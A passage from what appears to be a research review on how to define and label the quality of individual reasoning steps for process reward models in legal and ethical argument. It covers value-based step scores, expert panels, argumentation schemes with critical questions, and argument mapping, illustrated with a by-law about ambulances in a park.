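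Value estimates are attractive because nobody has to label any steps. *FreePRM* (2025) uses the crudest method. It first assumes that every step is correct if the final answer is correct, and incorrect otherwise. It then lets the scorer put some probability on a third, undecided state, to soften the effect of bad labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model so that the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a response and a reference model's probability reflects whether the answer is right. That logarithm is a sum over the words of the response, so each step's share of it gives a step score without further training. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve the results further.

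Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, take value estimates beyond mathematics with a method called Probabilistic Process Supervision. It works as follows:

1. The model sees the question together with the accepted answer and writes several chains of reasoning. The method keeps the chain that makes the accepted answer most probable, and treats it as the reference chain.
2. The model then answers the question without seeing the accepted answer. The method cuts this new chain into pieces of equal length, which serve as steps.
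3. After each step except the last, the method calculates how probable the model finds the remainder of the reference chain, trying every possible starting point in it. The step's score is the largest gain in log-probability over a version with the new reasoning masked out.
4. The last step's score is the log-probability of the accepted answer, given the whole new chain.
5. A weighted average, in which later steps count for more, turns the step scores into one reward.

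In symbols, if p_i is the new chain up to step i, s_t is the reference chain from point t onwards and q is the question, the score of an intermediate step is

r_i = max_t [log P(s_t | q, p_i) − log P(s_t | q, masked p_i)]

Only the question and the accepted answer come from outside the model. Suppose two lawyers agree about the merits of every sentence in the ambulance answer but disagree about whether a penalty is due. The lawyer who says it is due would probably get a reference chain that stops at the breach, so step 3 would score well and step 4 badly. The other lawyer's reference chain would probably go through the statute, so step 4 would score well. The reasoning is the same in both cases and the scores differ only because the accepted answer does, so in this sense the method spreads outcome supervision over the steps.

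The choice of reference chain does not guarantee soundness either. The false premise "An ambulance is not a vehicle" makes "no penalty is due" very probable, so a chain built on it could be chosen as the reference.

Spreading the outcome over the steps can still help training. On a reading-comprehension test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 70.7% with the step reward and 68.4% without it. With a randomly chosen reference chain, it averaged 66.2%, worse than with no step reward. The method uses the step reward only when every well-formed attempt at a question fails; otherwise, the outcome alone sets the reward.

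Zhong and colleagues chose tasks with objectively correct outcomes, but the graders still sometimes disagreed. On medical exam questions, two large commercial models each accepted 19.2% of the untrained model's answers, while a small model trained for grading accepted 27.0%. In law or ethics, a dispute over the correct answer would affect every step score.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's main theorem shows that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from step rewards, provided that the data cover the relevant situations well enough. This does not make step labels unnecessary, because the theorem assumes that each step has a true reward and that the outcome is their sum, and it guarantees accuracy only for the total. If two steps always appear together, no number of outcomes can show which of them earned the reward. That may not matter to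 someone who wants only the right answer, but it matters a great deal when the reasons must also be right, as in a judgment that the losing side can appeal.

Arunkumar and colleagues could test this because their program also calculates which features determine each decision. They compared pairs of explanations of differing quality. A check based only on the decision scored the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time, counting each tie as half, which is no better than chance.

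### Endorsement by competent experts

A step could also count as good if more than a set share of a panel would accept it. The definition has to specify who is on the panel, what they know and exactly what question they answer.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, asked 200 volunteers about four rules, including a park's ban on vehicles. When someone broke a rule's wording without harming its purpose, an estimated 62% called it a violation. Among the 98 volunteers who were law students or graduates, the figure was 58%. An ambulance on a call arguably fits this description, so a majority of such a panel might endorse step 3 while a large minority objected. But the evidence is indirect, because the study's park example was a toy car, which most people did not consider a vehicle, and the park rule was the only one that did not follow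 the overall pattern.

Before counting votes, it helps to know why the panel disagrees. Suppose three labellers fault step 3. One misread the by-law, and rereading it would correct the mistake. Another took "broke the by-law" to mean "owes a penalty", and clearer instructions would probably change that label. The third believes that a rule does not cover conduct that leaves its purpose unharmed. Neither rereading nor clearer instructions would change this label, because the labeller has a different view of what rules are for.

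*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to find careless labels. Its annotators labeled whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or left it open, and explained each label in writing. In a later round, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. In the published examples, a label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts the explanation, even if a colleague does. The remaining labels count as human label variation. *EVADE* (2025), a follow-up that uses explanations written by language models, defines this as different but plausible labels for the same item. The method misses mistakes that an annotator repeats in the later round, and it roughly doubles the reading.

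*Ambiguity.* In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) had two experts in human-rights law mark the facts that supported their predictions in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. The experts agreed only weakly. The clearest cause was missing information about what the applicant had alleged. Carelessness was unlikely, because both experts had helped to write the guidelines. Agreement was significantly lower for allegations that the court's database had omitted, and for Article 6, on fair trials, which has many sub-parts that the task did not distinguish. Better instructions could fix both problems, but not what Xu and colleagues call normative uncertainty, where the law itself is abstract enough to support several readings.

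*Values.* In another experiment by Struchiner and colleagues, a restaurant banned dogs to avoid nuisance and a customer brought in a guide dog. On scales from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 6.5 for whether it was a dog and 2.5 for whether it bothered other customers. They largely agreed about the facts, yet 48% said the customer had broken the rule and the rest disagreed. Some may have understood "broke the rule" differently, so ambiguity and values are not sharply separate. People also gave more weight to moral purposes in conditions that encouraged quick judgements, and more to the wording in analytic conditions. Asking labellers to check the text carefully may therefore favour the side that relies on the wording.

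### Doing a job that the procedure requires

Many institutions prescribe what a piece of reasoning must contain. A legal answer might have to state the rule, apply it to the facts, consider exceptions and give a result. Under this meaning, a step is good if it meets one of these requirements. All five steps pass because step 1 states the rule, steps 2 and 3 apply it, step 4 considers an exception and step 5 gives the result.

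A checklist like this detects omissions well. The shorter answer that goes straight from the breach to a penalty never considers exceptions, and a labeller can see that without knowing whether any exist. But the omission is a fault in the whole answer, so it can't be assigned to a particular step. The checklist is also a poor measure of quality, because the sentence "No exemption appears to apply" satisfies it whether or not anyone has looked for one.

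Procedure can also conflict with usefulness. A fair answer might include the council's best argument, perhaps that the crew could have used the road around the park. If including that argument makes the model more likely to reach the wrong result, a value estimate will penalise the step even though fair procedure requires it.

### When the meanings give opposite labels

Suppose another answer replaces steps 2 and 3 with the line "An ambulance is not a vehicle, so the driver did not break the by-law" and again concludes that no penalty is due. The table compares that line with the original step 3, assuming that the statute defeats step 3 and that "no penalty is due" is the accepted answer.

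| Meaning of "good" | "So the driver broke the by-law" | "An ambulance is not a vehicle, so the driver did not break the by-law" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound so far | Good | Bad, because the premise is false |
| Survives the best challenge | Bad, because the statute defeats it | Bad, because its premise is easy to refute |
| Raises the chance of the accepted answer | Bad, because some continuations stop at the breach | Good, because nearly all continuations end with "no penalty" |
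| Experts endorse it | Split | Bad |
| Does a required job | Good, because it applies the rule | Good, because it applies the rule, though wrongly |

The two labels, soundness so far and usefulness, disagree in both columns. A scorer trained for usefulness would score the false statement about ambulances above a reasonable reading of the by-law. Averaging the labels would not help much, because both lines would score near the middle of the scale for opposite reasons.

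### What a labeller can check and what needs judgement

Some parts of a step are easier to label than others, whatever a project decides the label means. A part is checkable if anyone with the same sources and instructions should get the same result. For example, people can check whether a source exists, whether a quotation matches it, whether a figure follows from other figures and whether two claims conflict. It usually takes judgement to decide what is relevant, how much weight it deserves, how close an analogy is and whether the reasons are sufficient.

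Here is an invented note to a council, with its sentences numbered:

> (1) By-law 4 states that "no vehicle may enter the park". (2) The gate log shows 12 ambulance visits last year, 9 of them on emergency calls, so a quarter were not emergencies. (3) A court once excused a fire engine that crossed a school field, and an ambulance in a park is much the same. (4) Since ambulances enter only in emergencies, the council should exempt them altogether.

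| Sentence | Checkable | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By-law 4 exists and contains those words | Whether it is the rule that matters here |
| 2 | The log gives 12 and 9; 3 out of 12 is a quarter | Whether one year of visits is enough to go on |
| 3 | The court decided such a case and excused the driver | Whether the two situations are alike in the ways that matter |
| 4 | "Only in emergencies" conflicts with sentence 2 | Whether quick access outweighs the other visits, and whether the reasons justify a complete exemption |

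The checks find a contradiction in sentence 4. But if the writer changed "only" to "mostly", the note would pass every check and the council would still not know whether to grant the exemption. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not how much it matters. A miscounted visit, for example, might not weaken the recommendation. Passing every check is much weaker evidence of a good argument than failing one is of a mistake.

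*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit mechanical checks, such as checking arithmetic or replaying a model's tool calls, over judgements of plausibility wherever possible. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses a checker for questions about financial reports that verifies intermediate arithmetic and the origin of citations without seeing the correct answer. A similar checker could handle most of the middle column of the table above, though "conflict" depends on what the words mean and will sometimes need a person to judge it.

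Some evidence suggests that judging groundedness and judging validity call for different scorers. Lee and Hockenmaier analysed published results on REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, and found only a weak correlation between how well models judged groundedness and how well they judged validity. A model trained to compare pairs of texts did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 percentage points below general language models on validity.

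Sufficiency and relevance become checkable when the rules are complete and a program can run them. In the access-rule experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues, a set of facts is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other facts vary, and a program can test this by going through every variation. A fact is relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, which a program can also check. Tax thresholds and benefit rules might come close to meeting these conditions, but the council's decision about ambulances does not.

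### Graded, conditional and distributional labels

A simple alternative to labelling a step "right" or "wrong" is to grade its strength, with 0.6 for a fairly strong step. The number needs a definition, since 0.6 could also mean a 60% chance of reaching the accepted answer or the support of 60% of experts. Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones once they had filtered out noisy data, and argued that a step's correctness should be deterministic. That argument does not apply to defeasible steps, which can support their conclusions more or less strongly. Their soft labels also measured the chance of reaching the correct answer, so the result is not evidence against grading strength.

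The main difficulty with grading is getting people to use the scale in the same way. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants don't use a scale. They see two possible vehicles and choose which would be the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign. Many such comparisons give a ranking with distances between the items. Labellers could compare steps in the same way, but the ranking wouldn't show which steps are acceptable, because the best of ten bad steps would still come first.

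Grades can also have several parts. In *From Answer to Think*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) score a whole chain of reasoning on confidence, relevance and coherence, partly because step scorers can miss errors that span several steps when each step is fine by itself. They used the scores to choose among answers to a preference benchmark. For one model, random choice was right 67.2% of the time, while the weighted score and coherence alone were each right 78.6% of the time, so confidence and relevance added almost nothing. They set the weights by searching for the best values on a validation set, but in ethics people might disagree about the weights themselves.

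A conditional label states what would defeat the step. For step 3 it might read "good unless an exemption covers the vehicle". This label is correct for both the five-step answer and the shorter one that ends in a penalty, so a scorer that reads only the steps so far no longer has two correct labels for the same input. It also shows where the shorter answer goes wrong, which is in reaching its conclusion before settling whether an exemption covers the vehicle.

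Writing the conditions takes expertise, and the labeller may miss some. But some conditions apply widely. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the exception for ambulances comes from how people give and follow instructions, not from the meaning of "vehicle", so a similar emergency would excuse breaking an instruction with different wording. Labellers could therefore write some exceptions once for a whole class of rules. However, they might write "unless an exception applies" everywhere, which is always true and gives a scorer nothing to learn from. Someone also has to decide whether each condition holds in a given case, which may need as much judgement as the original label.

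A distributional label records how a panel divided, for example 62% for and 38% against. The loss used for ordinary step labels still works if the label y is 0.62 instead of 0 or 1, and it is lowest when the scorer also outputs 0.62. This preserves real disagreement that a majority vote would erase, but it also preserves careless and confused labels unless someone removes them first.

It also takes many more labellers. With 10 people and a true share of 0.62, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 10), or about 0.15, so the label could easily fall below one half. With 100 people, the standard error drops to about 0.05, but each step costs ten times as much to label.

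A model can learn to ignore a panel's disagreement even when the scorer records it accurately. Suppose 62% of the panel endorses the conclusion "the driver broke the by-law", 38% endorses the opposite, and the reward for each conclusion equals its share. If the model gives the first conclusion with probability q and the opposite with probability 1 − q, its expected reward is 0.62q + 0.38(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The model would therefore learn to give the majority's conclusion every time.

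## Argumentation schemes and critical questions as a basis for labels

Argumentation schemes could make conditional labels much easier to write, because steps of the same kind tend to fail in the same ways. For example, an appeal to an expert fails if the expert was speaking outside their field, whether the subject is sunscreen or tax law.

Each of these patterns of everyday inference consists of premises, a conclusion and a list of critical questions, which test whether a particular use of the pattern holds up. *Argumentation Schemes*, a 2008 book by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, describes about 60 main schemes, and much later research starts from it. Here are two of them in simplified form:

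| | Argument from expert opinion | Argument from analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | E is an expert in a field; E says that A is true, and A belongs to that field | Case 1 is similar to case 2; A is true in case 1 |
| Conclusion | A is presumably true | A is presumably true in case 2 |
| Critical questions | Is E a genuine expert? Is A within E's field? What exactly did E say? Is E trustworthy? Do other experts agree? What evidence supports E's claim? | Is A really true in case 1? Do the cases differ in a way that matters? Is there another case like case 1 in which A is false? |

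*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates both schemes with arguments about sunscreen. If the argument is that Dr Smith says nobody needs sunscreen in May, a listener can ask whether Dr Smith knows about skin care and exactly what the doctor said. If the argument is that a friend went without it yesterday and was fine, the listener can ask whether today's weather is similar and whether the two people have similar skin. Most of these questions are meant to uncover undercutting defeaters, such as Dr Smith being a dentist.

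### Scoring one step

The lists of questions suggest a way to label steps:

1. Identify the scheme that the step uses.
2. Reword the scheme's critical questions to fit the case.
3. Reward the step if the questions have good answers.

Suppose the note to the council about ambulances in the park adds this step: "The head of the ambulance service says that crossing the park saves three minutes a call, so it does." This is an argument from expert opinion, so six critical questions apply to it.

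| Critical question | What a labeller can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Is she a genuine expert? | Her post and qualifications | Whether managing a service is enough |
| Is the claim within her field? | Whether her job covers route planning | How closely the job has to match the claim |
| What exactly did she say? | Her letter, which reads "up to three minutes at rush hour" | Very little |
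| Is she trustworthy? | Her service would gain from an exemption | Whether that makes her estimate unreliable |
| Do other experts agree? | Whether other published estimates differ | Whose estimates count |
| What evidence supports the claim? | The ambulances' GPS logs | Whether the logged trips are typical |

The letter defeats the step as written, since "up to three minutes at rush hour" is a weaker claim than three minutes a call. A labeller can see this without an opinion on whether ambulances belong in the park. The question about trust is different because, although anyone can establish that the service would gain from an exemption, supporters and opponents would probably disagree about how much that matters.

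Arguments from analogy give a labeller less to check. In the note's comparison between an ambulance and a fire engine, a labeller can confirm the court's decision and search for a similar driver whom another court punished, although finding none would prove little. The remaining question is whether the two cases differ in a way that matters, which restates the original dispute.

The answers also have to be turned into a score. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, includes the share of applicable critical questions that an argument answers as one component of its score. If the note answered every question well except the one about the letter, it would get 5/6, or 0.83, on this component for a step that misreports its source. Each critical question describes a separate way for the step to fail, so one bad answer can be enough to make it unsound. Scoring the step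 by its worst answer would catch the misquotation, but it would also give a good step a low score because one expert disagreed. Neither rule helps unless someone judges how good the answers are, since a bare assertion such as "She is entirely trustworthy" would otherwise count as an answer.

### Who has to raise the questions

Walton's schemes come from the study of dialogue, in which one person makes an argument and another may challenge it. *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2018) notes in a footnote that some theorists instead treat the critical questions as fixed exceptions, which either hold or do not. The choice affects the label, because on the dialogue view the ambulance step stands until someone asks to see the letter, whereas it was bad from the start if the questions are fixed exceptions.

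Even in a dialogue, asking a question should not always be enough to defeat an argument. Otherwise "might she be biased?" would defeat every appeal to an expert. Carneades, a formal model of argument that Thomas Gordon and Walton published in 2006, therefore treats some critical questions as presumptions and others as exceptions. The arguer has to support a presumption once someone questions it, whereas an exception counts only if the challenger supports it. In the ambulance case, it would be reasonable to expect the note's author to produce the letter on request, and a critic who alleges bias to offer some evidence.

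A model's chain of reasoning usually has no opponent, so a labelling project has to decide who will raise the critical questions. It could require the model to answer every question in advance, but the answers are often defeasible steps with critical questions of their own. If the six answers each raise three more questions, and the answers to those each raise three more, the model has to write 6 + 18 + 54 = 78 extra steps to defend one sentence. Alternatively, a labeller or a second model could raise only the questions that seem likely to undermine the step. This takes much less work, but a weak questioner would miss bad steps.

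### Whether annotators can identify schemes

Someone has to identify the scheme before the procedure can start. The most encouraging evidence that people can do this reliably comes from Visser and colleagues' 2018 study of the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Earlier annotators had marked 505 inferences in the transcript, each from one or more premises to a conclusion. Two annotators with training in argument analysis and prior knowledge of Walton's schemes then each classified 55% of the inferences, choosing from 60 schemes and a label for arguments that fitted none. The two sets overlapped on 10.2% of the inferences, and the annotators' agreement on these, measured by kappa, was 0.723.

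*A Decision Tree for Annotating Argumentation Scheme Corpora* (Lawrence, Visser and colleagues, 2020) describes a decision tree that annotators used to replace a choice among 60 schemes with a series of choices between two options. For example, Clinton argued that gun sales to people on the terrorist watch list should be banned because anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. The argument does not depend on a source's opinion or character. Its conclusion is about a course of action, which it supports by direct comparison with another action rather than by its outcome, so the tree leads to the label "practical reasoning from analogy".

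The annotators found a scheme for 491 of the 505 inferences and used 38 of the 60 schemes. Some schemes were hard to tell apart. When Clinton said she would raise taxes on the wealthy because it was time they paid their fair share, one annotator chose practical reasoning, which is about promoting goals, and the other chose argument from values.

The kappa of 0.723 was calculated from only about 50 inferences. If these had the same mix of schemes as the whole debate, chance would produce about 7% agreement, and the kappa would mean that the annotators agreed on roughly three-quarters of the inferences. With a sample this small, the true kappa could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.85. It is also almost no evidence of how well annotators agree on the two schemes in the table above. The whole debate contained three arguments from expert opinion and eight from analogy, so the shared sample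 probably included about one argument from analogy and none from expert opinion.

Other studies have found much lower agreement. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2016), in *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes*, had nine graduate students with no background in linguistics or argumentation annotate 30 short persuasive essays, with three students per essay. The students read the guidelines but had no formal training, and they chose from nine options taken from a different classification of schemes. Their agreement was 0.1 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

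The team then revised the guidelines and gave the ten essays with the lowest agreement to two trained non-experts and one expert. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the debate study, reports that agreement rose to 0.307. It also reports results from earlier work. A team led by Yi Song used three broad schemes and got kappas from 0.364 to 0.848, while a team led by Anna Lindahl found low agreement on Swedish newspaper editorials.

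Training is the most likely explanation for much of this spread. The debate's annotators already knew Walton's schemes, and Musi and colleagues got better results when they used trained annotators, even on the hardest essays. But they changed the guidelines at the same time, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

Having fewer categories did not reliably raise agreement. The study with 60 schemes had far higher agreement than the one with nine options, and when Musi and colleagues merged their nine options into four broad groups, agreement did not change significantly. Visser and colleagues also classified the debate under a system by Jean Wagemans, which splits the choice of scheme into three simpler choices, including whether a statement is about fact, value or policy. Kappa ranged from 0.658 to 0.851 for the simpler choices but was 0.689 for the resulting type of argument,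 slightly lower than with Walton's 60 schemes.

A short list of schemes also leaves more arguments without a label. Hans Hansen and Walton studied 256 arguments by candidates in a Canadian provincial election, using fourteen schemes and a "none of the above" option. Six coders, including two experts in argumentation, found some arguments difficult to classify because key terms in the schemes were too open to interpretation. Richard Duschl began with nine of Walton's schemes and ended up with four broader labels, apparently to improve agreement. Broad labels are less useful here because the critical questions belong to the specific schemes.

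For both the debate and the essays, the annotators worked on text in which other people had already marked the premises and conclusions. Their kappas therefore don't measure disagreement about where the arguments are, which a project starting from a model's raw output would also face. Musi and colleagues also found that many of the links already marked as support in their essays contained no real argument, and that this strongly affected disagreement.

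### Recognising a scheme and judging its use

Two people can agree that a step appeals to an expert and still disagree about whether to believe the expert. Musi and colleagues therefore warn against using critical questions to identify schemes. Annotators who do so may confuse making an argument with making a sound one, and overlook bad arguments. A labelling project would do better to identify the scheme another way, such as with the decision tree, and use the critical questions only to judge the step.

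Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence have already tried something close to the proposed labelling rule. According to *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), a paper on classifying fallacies, they labelled an argument in a 2023 dataset fallacious if its critical questions had no satisfactory answer. The dataset contained only fourteen arguments, one valid and one fallacious for each of seven schemes, and language models struggled to tell them apart. *Beyond Logical Forms* also notes that Walton's schemes cover only a limited number of fallacies. A step could therefore pass every question on its scheme's list and still be fallacious.

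Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, show how a scorer could learn to recognise schemes without learning to judge them. They trained a classifier on CoCoLoFa, a dataset of news comments labelled with eight types of fallacy or "none". They had a language model write sound arguments, each using the same scheme as a fallacious comment. For example, a fallacious comment about the climate might cite a talk-show host, and its sound counterpart would cite a climatologist. The classifier flagged 58.9% of the sound counterparts as fallacies, compared with 16.6% of the comments labelled "none".

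To find out what the classifier was responding to, the team also generated arguments on the same topics that used one of the other seven schemes. The classifier gave 85.9% of these the fallacy label that goes with their own scheme, and only 0.4% the label of the comment they replaced. It had learned to recognise the schemes and treated each as a sign of a fallacy. The training data contained few counterexamples. In a sample of 183 "none" items from four datasets, two annotators found only three sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies.

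Three general language models with no training on the dataset also tended to label the sound arguments by scheme, though the more capable of the two Claude models did so less than the other. The result depended on the instructions. When asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it was, all three models flagged the sound counterparts less often than they flagged the dataset's own "none" comments. Training data for a step scorer should therefore include good and bad examples of every scheme. If nearly all the appeals to experts in the data are bad, the scorer may learn to mark down every appeal to an expert.

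People judge an argument fairly well when they can see its scheme and critical question. Three volunteers judged 72 of the sound counterparts this way, and the team counted 67 as valid. The volunteers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.69 on Gwet's AC1, which works better than kappa when nearly all the items belong to one category. They also caught at least six of eight fallacies that the team had planted. But a language model had written the 72 arguments to be sound, and another had already filtered out arguments that failed its checks. The volunteers would probably agree less about the harder cases that arise in real disputes.

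### Language models that write critical questions

Language models could take over the second stage of the procedure, asking the questions. One approach is to fill the gaps in Walton's templates. In *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), Calvo Figueras and Agerri had two annotators pick out the words for each gap. Agreement was 0.88 on a sample of 174 gaps, but 39% of the resulting questions needed editing by hand, mainly for grammar.

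The same researchers' 2025 dataset contains nearly 5,000 questions about 220 passages from political debates and online discussions. Some questions came from templates and others from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if, for example, it was off-topic or could apply to any text. After two rounds of improvements to the guidelines, two annotators still agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54.

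Models did much worse as judges. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked three language models to apply the guidelines directly, none had a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels. The best of them did far better at the easier task of finding a question with the same meaning in a list that people had already labelled and copying its label. Its kappa with people doing the same matching was 0.57. The model needed human judgements to compare against, as with reference answers in mathematics.

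*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition based on the dataset. Thirteen teams submitted systems that wrote three questions for each of 34 passages. Of the winning entry's 102 questions, 69 (67.6%) were useful, compared with 52.9% and 44.1% for the organisers' two baseline models. Automatic scoring had given the winner only 50.0%, because many of its good questions had no match in the reference list and counted as useful only after people read them. The leading entries used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well do better.

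Some mistakes came from missing context. In one short passage, Clinton defended her record on a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. A critical question based on an invented fact could lead a labeller to mark down a good step.

Three of the four best teams reported that giving their systems the schemes helped, but two others saw too little gain to include them in their final entries, and one of those two found that its questions became rigid. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, in which one model writes candidate questions and another picks the best three. In tests with small open models, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful when the prompts left out the schemes, and 56.5% when the prompts listed them. Writing some questions each way and choosing from the combined list raised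 the figure to 62.4%. Walton's lists therefore seem to work better as a source of ideas than as a fixed checklist.

Choosing among the candidate questions was harder than generating them. In another of the team's tests, 55.9% of the questions were useful when three were picked at random and 59.3% when the model picked them, while a perfect choice would have given 93.5%. The small model had usually generated enough good questions, but the model choosing among them did only slightly better than random selection. The winning entry used the larger GPT-4o for both steps.

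These scores measure only whether a question could challenge an argument. To label a step, someone also has to answer the question and decide whether the argument still holds.

### Putting the whole procedure together

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, come closest to testing the full proposal, though they apply it to whole arguments instead of single steps. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. A judge model identified the main scheme in each response, usually from a list of thirteen, and reworded its critical questions to fit the dilemma. The model under test then answered the questions. Two judge models scored each answer from 1 to 3 on whether its claims were acceptable, were relevant, and gave adequate grounds for the conclusion. The judges also scored each defence as a whole,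 and a defence failed if it got the lowest score on any criterion.

The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of 3,389 cases. About 18% of defences failed, so if both judges failed them at that rate, chance agreement would be about 70% and kappa about 0.65. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for two-thirds of the failures, and the judges disagreed on roughly 30% of those two models' defences. Since about half of these defences failed, kappa for each model was only around 0.4. The judges agreed most on models that rarely failed. Both Claude and Llama are atypical, because Claude was also one of the judges and Llama often ignored the required format, so the judges were partly scoring formatting errors.

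The choice of scheme was unstable too. For each dilemma, the team applied the procedure once to the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict and once to the justification it gave afterwards. The procedure assigned both the same scheme in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Some of the difference may be inconsistency in the judge, since a single model did all the classifying. Each scheme has its own critical questions, so the same verdict can be tested with different questions depending on how the model presents it. This may not affect scores much, because Henselmans and colleagues found similar scores across the common schemes.

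A more serious difficulty arises when a model changes its claim in response to a question. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their arguments in only about 2% of scored defences. More often, they qualified a claim that a question had challenged. Defences with low scores for grounds contained about 50% more words such as "might" and "perhaps" than the others. Some of these qualifications may have been attempts to avoid commitment and others sensible concessions, but Henselmans and colleagues say that their scoring cannot distinguish between the two.

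If asked in the ambulance step what the head of the service actually said, a careful model would reply that crossing the park saves up to three minutes, and only at rush hour. The critical question has led to a better claim, but one that gives weaker support for a complete exemption. A judge that produces labels by scoring the defence on its grounds could therefore mark the model down for the correction.

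## Dividing an argument into steps and mapping their links

The steps in a paragraph of legal or political argument are not marked, so someone has to find them before anyone can label them. Mathematical solutions usually come already divided into lines, and the annotators who classified schemes in the Clinton–Trump debate worked on inferences that other people had marked. The usual tool for finding the steps is an argument map, a diagram of an argument's claims and the links of support and attack between them.

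To map an argument, the mapper divides the text into units that each contain one claim, links units that support or attack one another, and adds any premises the author left unstated. A labeller then scores the links as steps, since each link is a move from one or more units to another. The mapper's choices in any of these tasks can therefore add, remove or change a step the labeller scores.

### One letter, two maps

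Suppose a resident writes to the council about the park, with the units numbered here:

> (1) The council should let ambulances cross the park. (2) The route saves up to three minutes a call. (3) Few people use the path, (4) so the risk to them is small.

Two careful readers could draw it like this:

```
Separate reasons          Joint reasons

3 → 4 → 1                 3 → 4 ─┐
2 ────→ 1                        ├─→ 1
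                          2 ─────┘
```

On the left, the time saved and the small risk are separate reasons to let ambulances in. On the right, they form a single reason, that a benefit outweighs a cost. Argumentation theorists call the left-hand pattern convergent and the right-hand pattern linked. The letter fits both patterns, but each gives the labeller different steps to score. The scores below are invented.

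| Step | Separate reasons | Joint reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Few people use the path, so the risk is small | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The route saves time, so let ambulances in | 0.6 | Not on the map |
| The risk is small, so let ambulances in | 0.1 | Not on the map |
| The route saves time and the risk is small, so let ambulances in | Not on the map | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A small risk is no more a reason to admit ambulances than to admit ice-cream vans, so that step deserves its score of 0.1. But the step appears only on the left-hand map. If a project scores arguments by their weakest step, the letter scores very badly on that map and well on the other, although neither mapper has misread it.

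Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, note that theorists still dispute the distinction between the two patterns and that it is often ambiguous in everyday writing. Their rules omit the distinction and give each premise one arrow to one target, so the letter would get the left-hand map whatever the resident meant. They argue that a later stage of analysis can sort out which premises belong together, but that stage would have to come before step labelling.

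### Cutting text into units

Stab and Gurevych collected 402 essays from an online forum where students post their writing for feedback. Three annotators marked the same 80 essays, following 31 pages of guidelines. One had worked on an earlier version of the project, and the other two learned the task only from the guidelines. All three looked for major claims (the author's overall position), claims (the main point of each argument for or against that position) and premises (the reasons). The table gives their chance-corrected agreement, first on which sentences contain each type of unit and then on where the units begin and end.

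| Type of unit | Sentences (kappa) | Boundaries (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Major claim | 0.877 | 0.810 |
| Claim | 0.635 | 0.524 |
| Premise | 0.833 | 0.824 |

Claims did worst mainly because annotators confused them with premises. In a chain of reasoning, the same unit can be both. *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a student's review of a business plan. The student argues that customers will wait twice as long for a parcel because the company repacks the goods itself, and cites the business plan as evidence of the repacking. Here the repacking is a premise, but it would be the claim if the student had left out the part about waiting. This confusion does little harm to step labels, because a labeller needs to know that the plan supports the repacking and the repacking supports the delay, but doesn't need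 to decide whether the repacking is a claim or a premise.

The boundaries between steps matter more. One of the essay annotators often left sentences whole when the others split them. For example, a sentence such as "Although technology sometimes complicates life, its convenience outweighs its drawbacks" can be split into a claim and a premise that attacks it. If it is left whole, the map shows only a single claim and loses the concession, so labellers can't credit the writer for raising the objection or assess whether the reply is good enough.

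In the German reviews, annotators also disagreed about whether phrases like "I think that" belonged to a unit. Such a phrase can work as a qualifier, like Toulmin's "presumably", and a labeller who sees the unit without it will judge a stronger claim than the student made. Sentence-level agreement on these reviews, measured by alpha, was only 0.55 for claims and 0.51 for premises, even though the three annotators were native speakers and had attended training sessions and three workshops. The essays may have been easier to annotate because students preparing for language tests learn to state a position, give reasons and restate the position at the end.

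Expertise probably helps. In *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023), fourteen annotators with two hours' training marked claims and evidence in reviews of research papers. Their agreement, measured by an alpha that took span boundaries into account, was 0.367. The team then refined the guidelines, and three team members reached 0.657 on 55 reviews. But these three had helped to write the guidelines, and the reviews came from a different collection, so the gain can't all be attributed to expertise.

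### Drawing the links

The annotators marked links in the essays using one merged set of units, so their agreement scores do not reflect disagreement about where units begin and end. They considered all 4,922 ordered pairs of units within the same paragraph. Kappa was 0.708 for support links and 0.737 for attack links.

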